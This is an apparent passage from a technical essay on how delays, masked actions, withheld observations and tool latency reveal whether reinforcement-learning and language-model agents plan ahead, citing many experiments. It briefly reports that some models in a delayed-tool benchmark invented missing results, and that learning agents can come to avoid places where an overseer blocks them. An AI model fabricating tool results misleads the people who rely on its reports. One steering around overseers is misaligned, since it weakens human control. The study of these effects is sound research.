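In all these tests, the environment pauses while the agent computes. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead had a small language model play the video games Frogger and Snake while the game kept running. They measured time in tokens, so with an interval of 50, the game advances after every 50 tokens, whether or not the model has chosen a move. If the model is still reasoning, its character does not move during that step, and a car may hit it.

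They trained several versions of the model. One learned in games that paused until it acted. A second had to answer before each interval ended. A third learned in games that kept running and gradually sped up, and it saw the new state of the game while still reasoning. The results below are for a Frogger task that none of these versions had practised, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back.

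| Training | Tokens per game step | Won | Lost through a wrong move | Lost by not moving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 400 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| Game waits | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Forced answer | 400 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Forced answer | 50 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Running game | 400 | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Running game | 50 | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The model that trained with a waiting game could find a safe route but often took too long. With 400 tokens per step, it won about half its games and never lost through a wrong move. With 50 tokens, its wins alone would suggest that it couldn't plan a route, but it hardly ever moved in time. It never lost through a wrong move at 50 tokens either, but this means little because it had few chances to make one.

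The model with forced answers always moved in time, but with 50 tokens it often moved in front of a car. The model that trained in a running game better balanced the risks of acting too late and acting badly, partly because it saw more recent information. In Snake, with 200 tokens per step, showing the model new states while it reasoned raised its score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 out of 1. Some planning that looks slow or shallow in a changing environment may therefore be good planning based on outdated information.

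Schneider and colleagues also trained a version that chose its moves without written reasoning. Time pressure had no effect on it, but it scored poorly at every speed. On familiar tasks, the model that trained in running games beat it by an average of 33%. Even a few dozen tokens of reasoning helped if the model had learned to stop in time.

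## Repeating, replacing and forbidding actions

In the running versions of Frogger and Snake, the game continued while the model was still choosing an action. An experimenter can also wait for the agent to choose, then repeat its previous action or carry out a random one instead, or can forbid some actions before the agent chooses.

### Repeating the previous action

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 video games that researchers use to test agents. The console had no source of random numbers, so almost every game starts in the same position and responds the same way to the same joystick movements. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

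Marlos Machado and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with a program called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has experienced as a branch of a tree, together with the rewards. It then follows the best sequence it has found so far, occasionally trying a random action to look for a better one. Because the game never varies, one try is enough to learn what an action does at a given point. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

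Sticky actions disrupt this. At each frame, the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 and otherwise carries out the new one. If the agent keeps choosing the new action, it takes effect k frames late with probability 0.75 × 0.25ᵏ. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds. But the chance that ten successive changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, and for fifty changes it is less than one in a million. After the first late change, the Brute soon reaches a history it has never recorded, while an agent that chooses its actions by looking at the screen can continue from wherever it is.

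Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns by a form of Q-learning and chooses its actions from the last few frames. They trained each agent for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions, and averaged its scores over the last 100 games:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
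| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The agents trained with the disturbance in place, so the table compares what the two methods can learn. It doesn't show whether a finished agent uses its observations. Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone came closer to testing that in 2015, when they compared two versions of another game-playing agent. The version trained without random disturbances did better in undisturbed games, but worse when the experimenters repeated or randomised some of its actions.

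Sticky actions also make the games a little harder, so a small drop in score isn't evidence of memorising. In *Dopamine*'s experiments, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a stronger successor, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

The test detects open-loop behaviour, whether or not a search produced it, so it doesn't separate planners from non-planners either. DQN simulates nothing and only picks the action with the highest estimated value, yet it copes well with sticky actions. The Brute fails, even though it searches for the best sequence by working backwards through its tree.

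### Random starts and random delays

Another way to discourage memorising is a *no-op start*, which makes the agent do nothing for a random number of frames, from 0 to k, before it takes control. The game keeps running during these frames, unlike during a thinking step. There are at most k + 1 starting positions, and the game is as predictable as before from each one. With k = 30, the Brute would need at most 31 good sequences instead of one. Machado and colleagues report that programs like the Brute still do well after such starts, and that the idle frames make no difference in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. Starting from positions in recorded human games has the same weakness. Success after a random start is therefore poor evidence that an agent uses what it sees later.

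Random delays disturb the whole game, but they give the agent less control than sticky actions do. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by hopping off. Suppose the agent is about to land on an edge and switches from hopping to doing nothing. With sticky actions, the switch will very probably take effect before the next hop, whereas with a random delay, the old action continues until the delay is over.

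An experimenter who sees the agent fall could think it failed to react when it actually lacked control. An agent that knew about the delays could avoid edges, so random delays make foresight more important.

### Finding the steps that matter

Replacing Q*bert's action with a random one can be fatal at the edge of the pyramid and harmless in the middle. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, used this kind of difference to find the steps that matter most to an agent's reward. They left the trained agent as it was and trained a second network, the mask, to interfere with it. At each step, the mask sees the state and either lets the agent's action through or replaces it with a different one chosen at random. If η is the expected total reward, training minimises

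|η(agent with mask) − η(agent alone)|,

while requiring the mask to replace at least a set share of actions. Without this requirement, the mask could reach zero by never interfering. The more likely the mask is to leave a step alone, the more important the step.

In Pong, where two players bat a ball back and forth, the mask replaced the agent's moves while the ball was flying towards the opponent and kept them while it was coming back. In one game of Connect 4, where players drop pieces into a grid to line up four, the mask picked out the winner's first move and last two moves.

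In the first of two tests of the masks, Cheng and colleagues checked whether the masked agents still earned about the same reward. Across ten games, the reward changed by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most. This mainly shows that the training worked, because the masks were trained to keep the reward the same.

The second test is more demanding because it randomises the steps that the mask protects. The agent plays normally up to the stretch of the game with the most important steps, acts at random throughout that stretch, and then plays normally again. If the explanation is faithful, its reward should change a lot. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, give the score for this test as

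log(d / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the game. If randomising a tenth of the game causes half of the largest possible change, the score is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6. If it takes 40% of the game to cause the same change, the score is only 0.2. StateMask scored higher than three other methods in all ten games.

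*RICE* also simplifies the training. It assumes that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the trained agent's own. Replacing actions then can't raise the expected reward, so the mask can maximise the reward plus a bonus α for every action it replaces. Roughly, it replaces an action when doing so lowers the expected reward by less than α. The new masks were about as faithful as the old ones and took 16.8% less time to train.

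The assumption fails if the agent makes a systematic mistake. Suppose a robot always walks into a trap beside a certain doorway. A random move would be better, so the simplified mask replaces the robot's move there, and the doorway looks unimportant. StateMask's original objective also penalises improvements, which discourages the mask from replacing that move. In line with this, Cheng and colleagues found that a mask trained only to maximise reward gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents. But the original objective can also miss important moves. If a good move and a bad one in the same game cancel out, the mask can replace both without changing the total reward.

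### What the agent treats as important

A step can decide the score without the agent having any strong preference about it. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, start from the agent's preferences instead. They give two definitions of a *critical state*:

- **By policy:** the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is below a threshold. With four actions, the entropy is 1.39 if the agent chooses evenly and 0.17 if it chooses one action 97% of the time.
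- **By value:** the agent's estimate Q(s,a) for the best action exceeds its average estimate for all actions by more than a threshold.

The first definition requires an agent trained to vary its actions wherever this barely reduces its reward. An ordinary reward maximiser may choose one action with near certainty in every state, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues found the definition less reliable even for agents trained this way, because an agent can vary its output without varying what it does. For example, if a car caps steering commands at 1, commands of 2, 5 and 9 all turn the wheel equally far, so an agent that switches between them looks undecided even though the car always steers the same way.

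Under either definition, how critical a step is can differ from how much it affects the outcome. In Huang and colleagues' example, a self-driving car treats it as critical to stop at an empty crosswalk, but not to stop for a pedestrian who crosses the road elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with a measure much like the value-based definition by disrupting agents during the 10% of steps that each method singled out. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask's choice of steps and by 36 with the value-based choice. In Connect 4, it fell by 35 and 23 points respectively. The agent's own estimates were therefore an imperfect guide to which steps most affected the result.

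The two kinds of importance differ most clearly when an agent has learned the wrong goal. The robot that found the key in the north-east corner of every training room may still head for that corner when the key is elsewhere. It may strongly prefer one move at every step, so every state is critical by its policy. But if it was never going to reach the key, replacing its moves can't lower its reward, and StateMask would rate them all unimportant.

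The experimenter could train another mask to preserve the robot's visits to the corner instead of its reward. That mask would leave the moves towards the corner unchanged. This still wouldn't prove that the corner is the robot's goal, because the experimenter could train a mask in the same way to preserve anything the robot reliably does, including side effects.

### Forbidding an action without telling the agent

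A policy network typically scores each action and then converts the scores into probabilities. To forbid an action, the experimenter replaces its score with a very low number, such as −100,000,000, before the conversion. This is called *action masking*.

As with the robot that couldn't go east, masking only rescales the remaining probabilities. The agent doesn't choose again with knowledge of the ban, and its scores for the remaining actions may still depend on the forbidden one. Suppose a robot can go to either of two rooms. The left room has a lever worth 10 and a button worth 1, the right room has a lever worth 6, and using any of them ends the episode. The robot's discount factor is 0.9. In the left room, its options are worth:

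| | Lever allowed | Lever forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 10 | – |
| Wait one step | 9 | 0.9 |
| Press the button | 1 | 1 |

Waiting is worth 9 in the first column only because the robot can pull the lever afterwards. If the robot chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and the experimenter masks the lever, the robot will wait more than 99.9% of the time, and may go on waiting for a very long time. A robot that recalculated the values would press the button, and one that had known at the start that the lever would be masked would have gone to the right room.

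Some planning programs recalculate the whole plan when an action is forbidden. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method for answering questions about a plan, such as why a warehouse robot makes a particular trip between two shelves. The program adds a condition to its model that forbids the trip, then makes a complete new plan. This can also change the robot's steps before the trip, whereas masking the trip when the robot reaches the first shelf can't.

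### Removing a mask used in training

Many games have far more commands than a player can use at one time, so researchers often block, or "mask", the invalid ones throughout training. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents this way to gather resources in a simple strategy game, then removed the mask. On a map of 4 × 4 squares, the average score fell from 40 to 33.5. On a map of 24 × 24 squares, it fell to 17.4, and the agent gave about 150 commands per game to squares without a valid unit, in games of at most 200 steps. A randomly chosen square on the larger map would contain a usable unit only 0.3% of the time, so the agent had still learned something about which units it could command.

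Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a much steeper decline. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, their best masked agent's score fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when they removed the mask. In a simpler game with corridors and doors, a similar agent's score fell from 1.0 to 0.3. With the mask, this agent opened doors only where there were doors to open, because the mask blocked the action everywhere else. Training had not taught the network to distinguish these places from others. Someone who only watched the masked agent might have thought it knew when it could open a door.

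The difference between the two studies may be partly due to how much of each action the masks covered. In the strategy game, the mask covered only which unit to command and which to attack. The agent had to learn the rest of each command, such as the direction of a move, for itself.

Zabounidis and colleagues largely solved the problem by also training the network to predict which actions were valid. When they used these predictions in place of the mask, the Craftax agent scored 43.2.

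Training without a mask can mislead an observer in a different way. "Descend" is useless in most of Craftax but necessary at a staircase. An unmasked agent learns to avoid the action long before finding a staircase, and because the network uses the same parameters everywhere, the agent avoids descending at staircases too. The probability of descending there fell from 1 in 43 at the start of training to less than 1 in 10,000. An agent that doesn't go down a staircase may therefore never have learned what "descend" does there, so an observer can't conclude that it has no interest in what is below.

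### Announcing the ban in advance

If an agent plans, news that it will lose an action later should change what it does now. The robot with the two rooms could be tested for this with its parameters frozen. The experimenter compares its first move in four conditions:

1. Every action is available.
2. She announces at the start that the lever in the left room will be unavailable.
3. She forbids the same lever but doesn't announce it.
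4. She announces that the button will be unavailable, which shouldn't matter to a robot that wants the lever.

A planner goes left in conditions 1, 3 and 4 and right in condition 2. Condition 3 shows the effect of the ban when the robot doesn't know about it, and condition 4 tests whether the robot changes direction after any announcement.

The experimenter can then lengthen both corridors equally. The robot chooses between 10γⁿ and 6γⁿ without the ban, and between γⁿ and 6γⁿ with it, where n is the number of steps to either room. Discounting shrinks both options by the same factor, so the ban should make even an impatient robot change direction if it prefers the larger of two values, however small they are. If the robot stops responding to the ban beyond a certain n, there is probably a limit on how far ahead it computes. If the robot searches, this limit is its search depth, which is one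 sense of "horizon".

The agent must be able to understand the announcement. A language-model agent can read it in its instructions, just as it can read news about its tools. A game-playing network needs an input for the announcement and must have learned what that input means.

Retraining the agent with the ban in place would not be an adequate substitute, because a change in its earlier steps could reflect its learning rule and not its planning. Langlois and Everitt analyse a form of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, that estimates an action's value from the later actions that actually take effect. After enough training, such an agent can learn to avoid places where an overseer blocks it, even if it never looks ahead when it chooses. If the estimate instead uses the later actions the policy would have chosen, the agent learns to ignore the overseer, like the Q-learning robot that kept trying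 the doorway.

Nobody appears to have published the full test, which would compare how a frozen agent acts when a ban at a later step is announced and when it isn't. In the closest match, *Know Your Action Set* (2022), Jain, Kosaka and colleagues trained agents with varying sets of available actions. Their agent starts a repair task with a nail if a hammer is available, and with something else if not. In another task, the agent had to reach a goal in a grid with lava, which it could cross only with the right digging skill. It took account of whether that skill was available before entering the lava, while an agent that ignored the other available actions learned a worse route.

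In both tasks, an early step depends on whether a later action is available, as the test requires. But the agents had practised with many sets of actions, so they could have learned a rule such as "enter lava only if digging is on the list", which would produce the same behaviour without search. An experimenter could make such rules a less plausible explanation by announcing bans unlike any in training, such as one that applies in a single place.

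Bush and colleagues ran a test close to an announced ban on their Sokoban network. Partway through a level, they added a wall that blocked the best route for a box. Because the network can see the wall, the ban is announced at the moment it takes effect. Internal probes showed that the network could change its plan to avoid the wall. When Bush and colleagues instead removed a wall to open a better route, the network switched to that route in some levels and kept its old plan in others. They suspect that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for improvements. An announced-ban test should therefore also include the reverse case, in which the experimenter tells the agent that a previously forbidden action will be available.

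## Delaying and withholding observations

When Bush and colleagues added a wall to a Sokoban level, the network observed it immediately. If that observation had arrived three steps late, the network might have pushed a box against the wall, and an observer could have attributed the mistake to poor planning. In Frogger, the model reasoned so slowly that its information was out of date by the time it acted. An experimenter can also deliberately delay or withhold observations to test whether an agent keeps track of what it can't see.

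### Acting on an old picture

A robot whose observations of a corridor arrive three steps late can work out where it is by keeping track of its moves. If its latest picture shows it in cell 4 and it has chosen "east" three times since then, it is now in cell 7, provided its moves never fail.

In general, with a delay of d steps, the agent knows the state it was in d steps ago and the d actions it has chosen since. Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, call this combination the *augmented state*, x. It contains all the information the agent needs to choose as well as the delay allows. From x, the agent can calculate its *belief* b(s|x), the probability that it is now in state s. For a delay of two steps, after actions a₁ and a₂ from a last seen state s₀, this is

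b(s|x) = Σ T(s₁|s₀,a₁) T(s|s₁,a₂),

where the sum runs over every state s₁ that the agent may have passed through.

Replacing ordinary states with augmented states makes the delayed problem a Markov decision process again, but a much larger one. With 100 cells and four moves, there are 100 × 4³ = 6,400 augmented states for a delay of three steps, and about 105 million for a delay of ten. Many methods therefore avoid learning a separate response to each augmented state. Some ignore the recent actions and respond only to the delayed observation. Others use the actions to estimate the present state, then choose as if there were no delay.

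The experimenter could instead show the robot current pictures and carry out each of its moves three steps late. Liotet and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Sascha Engelbrecht that the two kinds of delay are equivalent if the delay is constant. Either way, the robot knows one state and the three actions that follow it, which have already happened if the pictures are late and are waiting in a queue if the moves are late. It can no longer change those actions, and its new action takes effect after them. The rewards have to arrive late too, because the robot could learn something from an early reward about a state it hasn't seen yet.

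The equivalence applies to the best performance an agent could achieve. A particular trained agent may cope better with one kind of delay than the other, for example if its network takes queued actions as input but has no memory of past actions.

### Undoing the delay

In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) used a queue of actions to slow game-playing agents to human reaction times. The agents received the queue's contents along with the current state, so in principle they had all the information they needed. Longer delays still clearly lowered their scores in five of six Atari games and in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, because the agents had not learned how to use that information.

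Firoiu and colleagues then added a network P that predicts the next state from a state and an action. It starts from the current state and works through the queue:

ŝ₀ = current state, ŝᵢ₊₁ = P(ŝᵢ, i-th action in the queue, counting from zero).

After d predictions, the agent has estimated the state in which its new action will take effect, and it chooses an action for that state.

With a delay of four steps, agents that predicted all four did much better in head-to-head matches than agents that predicted two or none. Firoiu and colleagues also tested agents against a professional, the top player in the UK. With a delay of six steps, or about a fifth of a second, the predicting agent won three games and lost five. An agent without predictions lost all six of its games, although it had trained for seven days and the predicting agent for three.

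However, the predicting agents did slightly worse than the others against the game's built-in opponent. Firoiu and colleagues point out that this opponent is mostly predictable and easy to exploit, and that the extra network slows training. An agent can therefore cope with delay in an easy task without a predictive model.

This system also predicts only as far as the moment when the new action takes effect. An ordinary reactive policy then picks the action based on where the agent is predicted to be. Coping with a delay is therefore evidence that an agent can estimate its present situation, but not that it compares possible futures. Firoiu and colleagues suggest running the model further ahead to add planning later.

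### What even a perfect agent would lose

Now suppose each of the robot's moves fails with probability 0.1 and leaves it where it is. After three moves east, it is in cell 7 with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. It then earns 1 if it presses the button with the number of its own cell. Without a delay, it could always press the right button, but with a delay of three steps, even a perfect agent can do no better than press 7 and be right 73% of the time. An agent that takes the old picture as current presses 4, which is right only if all three moves failed, a probability of 0.001.

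The loss can jump when the delay grows by a single step. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, prove that for any delay d there is a task in which a perfect agent loses nothing at d steps but loses a substantial, fixed amount at d + 1. In a version of their example with d = 3, one of two lamps is lit at random and stays lit. The robot earns 1 for pressing the lever under the lit lamp, but only at the fourth step. With a delay of three steps, its first picture of the lamps arrives at the fourth step, just in time. With a delay of four, the robot has seen nothing when it has to choose, so it is right half the time.

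The robot's success rate falls from 100% to 50% between delays of three and four steps. The robot doesn't need to predict any change, and every other agent would show the same fall, so the fall isn't evidence that the robot can predict three steps ahead.

The agent's loss should therefore be compared with the smallest loss possible under the same delay. Let V₀ and V_d be the agent's average reward without a delay and with a delay of d steps, and let V*₀ and V*_d be the best achievable averages. Then

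V₀ − V_d = (V*₀ − V*_d) + [(V*_d − V_d) − (V*₀ − V₀)].

The first term on the right is how much the delay would lower a perfect agent's performance. The second is how much the delay widens the gap between the agent and a perfect one. If the robot in the corridor is right 98% of the time without a delay and 70% with one, it loses 28 points. A perfect agent would lose 27, so only 1 point is due to the robot's limitations. If the robot's moves never failed, a perfect agent would lose nothing, and all 28 points would be due to the robot's limitations.

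Finding V*_d can be difficult. Chen and colleagues note that planning with a constant delay is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. But they also show that a delay doesn't lower a perfect agent's score if the outcome of every action is certain, because the agent can then work out the present state from what it knows. An experimenter can use such an environment and tell the agent its starting state. This matters in the lamp example, where the lamps don't change before the robot has to choose, but a late first picture still lowers its score. In other environments, she can train a strong agent under the same delay and use its score as a lower bound on V*_d.

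### Seeing one frame in ten

Observations can also be withheld permanently. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019), the agent sees the real environment at each step only with some fixed probability. Otherwise, a second network generates an observation from the previous observation and the agent's last action. The agent's policy acts on whatever it receives, and its input doesn't indicate whether the observation is real. Freeman and colleagues call this withholding *observational dropout*. They trained the two networks together to earn as much reward as possible, and never trained the second one to make correct predictions.

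In one task, a pole hangs from a cart, and the agent has to swing it upright by moving the cart and then keep it balanced. Agents that saw 10% of the frames learned to do this. With 5%, they succeeded about half the time. Even at 10%, after any frame the agent sees, there is a 12% chance that it misses all of the next twenty.

To find out what the second network had learned, which these scores don't show, Freeman and colleagues used it as a simulator. They trained new policies entirely inside it and then tried them on the real cart. It is a separate network that can run by itself, unlike the world models in the theorems about adaptable agents, which are calculated from a policy. Several of the new policies swung the real pole up and balanced it briefly before it fell. The method worked most often with networks from agents that had seen only about 3–5% of the frames. Agents that saw many more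 frames could do the task without good predictions, so their networks never learned to make them.

The predictions were also wrong in ways that didn't matter much for the task. In one network's predictions, the pole balanced at a slant. In a grid with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical network learned to predict the view only for moves down and to the right. In a racing game, where agents could still drive with 70% of the frames missing, a network sometimes predicted a bend that wasn't there, until the next real frame corrected it.

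Freeman and colleagues warn that a model can be almost arbitrarily wrong and still be good enough. Their example is the easier task of balancing a pole that is already upright. They choose the numbers in the pole's equations of motion at random, find a steering rule that balances this imaginary pole, and apply the rule to the real one. This works for a wide range of wrong numbers. A rule that balances a long pole may well balance a shorter one too, so success is weak evidence of what length the agent assumes the pole to be.

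Doing well on few frames is therefore weak evidence of an accurate model. An experimenter could measure how much the predictions contribute by replacing them with a copy of the last real frame. If the agent does just as well, it didn't need the predictions. These agents also trained with missing frames, so an agent used to seeing every frame might react differently when some are suddenly missing.

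### A robot arm without its camera

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) withheld observations from two controllers for a simulated robot arm. One plans with a learned model of the world. At each control step, it predicts the results of 100 possible action sequences for five steps ahead and keeps the ten whose results come closest to a target image. It generates new sequences similar to those ten and repeats the selection, for three rounds in all, then carries out the first step of the resulting plan. The other, a policy called π₀, turns a camera image and a written instruction into a sequence of fifty actions, which lasts 25 control steps because each step consists of two actions.

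The researchers gave both controllers a new observation every 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 control steps. Between observations, the planner replanned from the states it predicted, while π₀ carried out the sequence of actions it had already produced. The tasks were close variants of ones the controllers had trained on, such as closing a tap instead of opening it. With gaps of up to ten control steps, the planner succeeded more than 90% of the time, while π₀ stayed below 30%. Both failed with gaps of 25.

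Despite the planner's apparent advantage, we can learn almost nothing about acting blind from the score of π₀, because it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at these tasks even with normal observations, compared with 98.8% for the planner. A fairer test would use the tasks the controllers trained on, where they scored 79.2% and 82.3% with normal observations.

The planner also had help, because its targets came from an expert's successful attempt at the same task with the objects in the same places. At each step, it found the image in that demonstration closest to its own current or predicted state, and aimed for the image five steps later. So even when blind, the planner had a series of images to follow. It still needed its learned model to follow them. In a separate comparison with normal observations, a planner with the same kind of targets but an untrained model succeeded only 0.8% of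 the time.

Without these intermediate targets, the planner did much worse. On sixteen tasks, it received one image of the finished task and either a new observation at every step or only the first one:

| Steps imagined | Success with observations | Success after the first observation only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 23% |
| 30 | 52% | 36% |

When observations were withheld, the planner that looked five steps ahead lost only about half as many points as the one that looked thirty steps ahead. The five-step planner was already failing most of the time for another reason, so better information couldn't help it much, and its smaller loss doesn't mean it predicted better. A small loss can therefore mean that an agent has a good model or that it makes poor use of what it sees.

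An observer also cannot tell from the arm's movements alone that only one controller was replanning. Without new observations, the planner's moves depend only on its last observation and its own calculations, as they would if it had fixed the sequence in advance. An experimenter could tell the two apart by replacing one action during a gap in observations and telling the controller which action had taken effect. The planner could account for the change in its predictions and correct its course, while a fixed sequence would continue as before.

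### How far away a target can be

Alrasheed and colleagues also measured how far away a target can be before the planner's model stops being useful. Starting from a moment in an expert's successful attempt, they compared the expert's next actions with 100 random sequences. They used the model to predict the result of each sequence and scored it by how close it came to what the expert saw L steps later. The *plannable range* is the largest L they tested at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

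The planner that imagined five steps had a plannable range of ten. The tasks took the expert between 16 and 53 steps, so most of a typical task lay beyond it. The limit depended mainly on how many steps the planner imagined, which is its search depth, the sense of "horizon" that matters here. This table gives the percentage of random sequences that beat the expert's in four tasks with doors and drawers:

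| Steps imagined | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 32.9% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model ranked actions poorly for a target 20 steps away, but the same model ranked them perfectly when it could simulate all 20 steps. Making the model 81 times larger improved its predictions, but the range over which it could plan stayed at ten steps. Model quality had some effect, since the range varied from five to ten steps depending on which network processed the camera images.

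The most direct evidence comes from replacing the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. With five imagined steps, this planner succeeded 92% of the time when its targets were five steps away, but only 41% of the time when they were twenty steps away. The learned model succeeded 40% of the time with targets twenty steps away.

Perfect prediction doesn't help because the planner judges a sequence by how close it comes to the target, and a place close to the target can still be many moves away. Suppose a robot stands beside a wall with a key directly on the other side, and the way round through the doorway takes eight moves. If it looks five moves ahead and picks the sequence that brings it nearest to the key in straight-line distance, it stays by the wall, even if it knows the room perfectly. It would find the key if it looked eight moves ahead, or if it scored the states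 where its search stops by a better measure, such as the number of moves still needed.

The blind planner did well with gaps of up to ten steps, and its plannable range was also ten steps. Alrasheed and colleagues describe the two limits as close, but the match may be a coincidence. The next longest gap they tested was 25 steps and the next target distance was 20, so the true limits could be far apart. The two limits also have different causes. Errors build up during a gap because nothing corrects the model's predictions, whereas the plannable range can be short even when every prediction is correct. The targets in the blind test were only five steps away, so the range shouldn't have limited the planner.

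### Tool results that arrive late

A language-model agent often depends on tools that take time to respond. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model two or three tasks at once and lets it make one tool call at a time. After a call, the model learns that the result isn't ready yet, and it can work on another task in the meantime. In one task, the model has to comment on a particular tweet, so it must first fetch the account's tweets to find that tweet's number.

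The best of 19 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed every task in a set 38% of the time. All 19 date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Weaker models often continued with the same task before the result arrived and made up the missing information. Switching often between tasks wasn't enough to do well, because a model also had to keep track of which pending result each task needed.

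For four models, results are available with and without the delay. Combining the sets of two and three tasks gives these success rates:

| Model | Immediate results | Delayed results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 15.9% | 6.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.7% | 31.0% |

The late results don't go out of date, and a perfect agent would wait for them or do something else first, so the delay shouldn't lower its accuracy. Any lost accuracy therefore comes from the models themselves, but it measures how well they keep tasks apart and follow the order of the steps, not how far ahead they plan. Scores also don't change consistently with the length of the delay. When results took two turns to arrive, GPT-4.1's score fell to 26%, but Qwen-Max's rose from 26% to 31%.

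We can learn more about how a model works from the invented details than from the scores, because the details show the model acting as if it already had the result. But the instructions may encourage this, since they set the model's goal as calling one function in each round and don't describe a way to wait. An experimenter should add an explicit "wait" action and see whether the errors disappear before treating them as a failure to understand delay.

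She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, tested waiting directly. A model had started a job on a simulated computer cluster and had to decide how many seconds to sleep before checking whether it was done. There were three kinds of job, which took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. After each round, the model received a summary of how long it had taken and how often it had checked. Its score, where lower is better, was

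number of checks × exp(extra waiting time / time the job took).

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them over the rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 waited for about the right length of time from the start. The smaller Qwen3-next always waited 60 seconds, but its scores were also competitive.

Under the formula, sleeping for 60 seconds would give scores of 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1, or 1.5 on average, if each job took exactly its average time. A model that knew the averages and slept for exactly that long would often wake up just before the job finished and need a second check, which gives a score of at least 2. The score therefore measures performance, but doesn't show whether a model estimates durations or always waits a minute.

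The changes from round to round are better evidence, but the prompt advised the models to start with a cautious wait and then shorten it, so Gemini and Claude may have just followed that advice. An experimenter could test this by making the jobs take twice as long halfway through, without telling the models. A model that learns from its results should then start to wait longer, against the advice, while one that always sleeps for a minute would keep checking too early.

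### Planning every call in advance

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a language model to use tools. A stepwise agent makes one call, reads the result and chooses the next call. A full-plan agent writes out all its calls before making any. It sees results only if a call fails, and then replans the remaining calls. It therefore works without most of the observations that the stepwise agent gets.

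Planning in full rather than step by step usually made little difference to accuracy. On one set of questions about a database, for example, GPT-4.1 mini answered 80.4% correctly with full plans and 80.6% step by step. But Gemini 3 Flash did better with full plans on another set (84.5% against 69.1%), and Qwen3-235B did better step by step on questions that required searching Wikipedia (61.5% against 51.7%). The full-plan agents typically needed a half to a third as much input text, because they called the model less often.

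Gemini's lower stepwise score doesn't seem to come from planning too few steps ahead. On that set, the stepwise agent repeated a call with the same inputs in 29.3% of questions, compared with 1.9% for the full-plan agent. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan after a failure makes a model less likely to retry the same step.

The experiment compares how well two set-ups perform. It doesn't show how far ahead a model plans on its own, because the experimenters decided how many calls the model had to write down, and a stepwise agent may already have a complete plan when it makes its first call.

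The questions also suited plans written in full beforehand. To find out whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees, an agent can plan to look up the parent company and then count the employees of "the result of step 1". The system fills in the name, so the agent doesn't need to know it in advance. Hiding the intermediate results from the agent does little harm if they only supply names and numbers for calls that it would make anyway.

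Withholding results would hurt performance more if they determined which tool to use next. Suppose a customer's record is in one of two archives, each with its own search tool, and an index shows which one. As in Murphy's two-move example, the best first step depends on whether the agent will see its result before taking the second. A stepwise agent should check the index, while a full-plan agent that has to commit to a single search should skip the index and search the more likely archive. An experimenter could give the same model this question under both sets of rules and compare its first tool calls.

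## Removing or silently changing an agent's tools

In the example with the two archives, both search tools work, and the experimenter changes only when the model sees their results. She could also remove one of the tools. Apart from writing to the user, a language-model agent acts only through its tools. A program around the model, called a *harness*, gives it a list of each tool's name, description and inputs. The model calls a tool by writing its name and inputs, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. An experimenter can therefore remove one way of acting while keeping the model, the request and the other tools the same.

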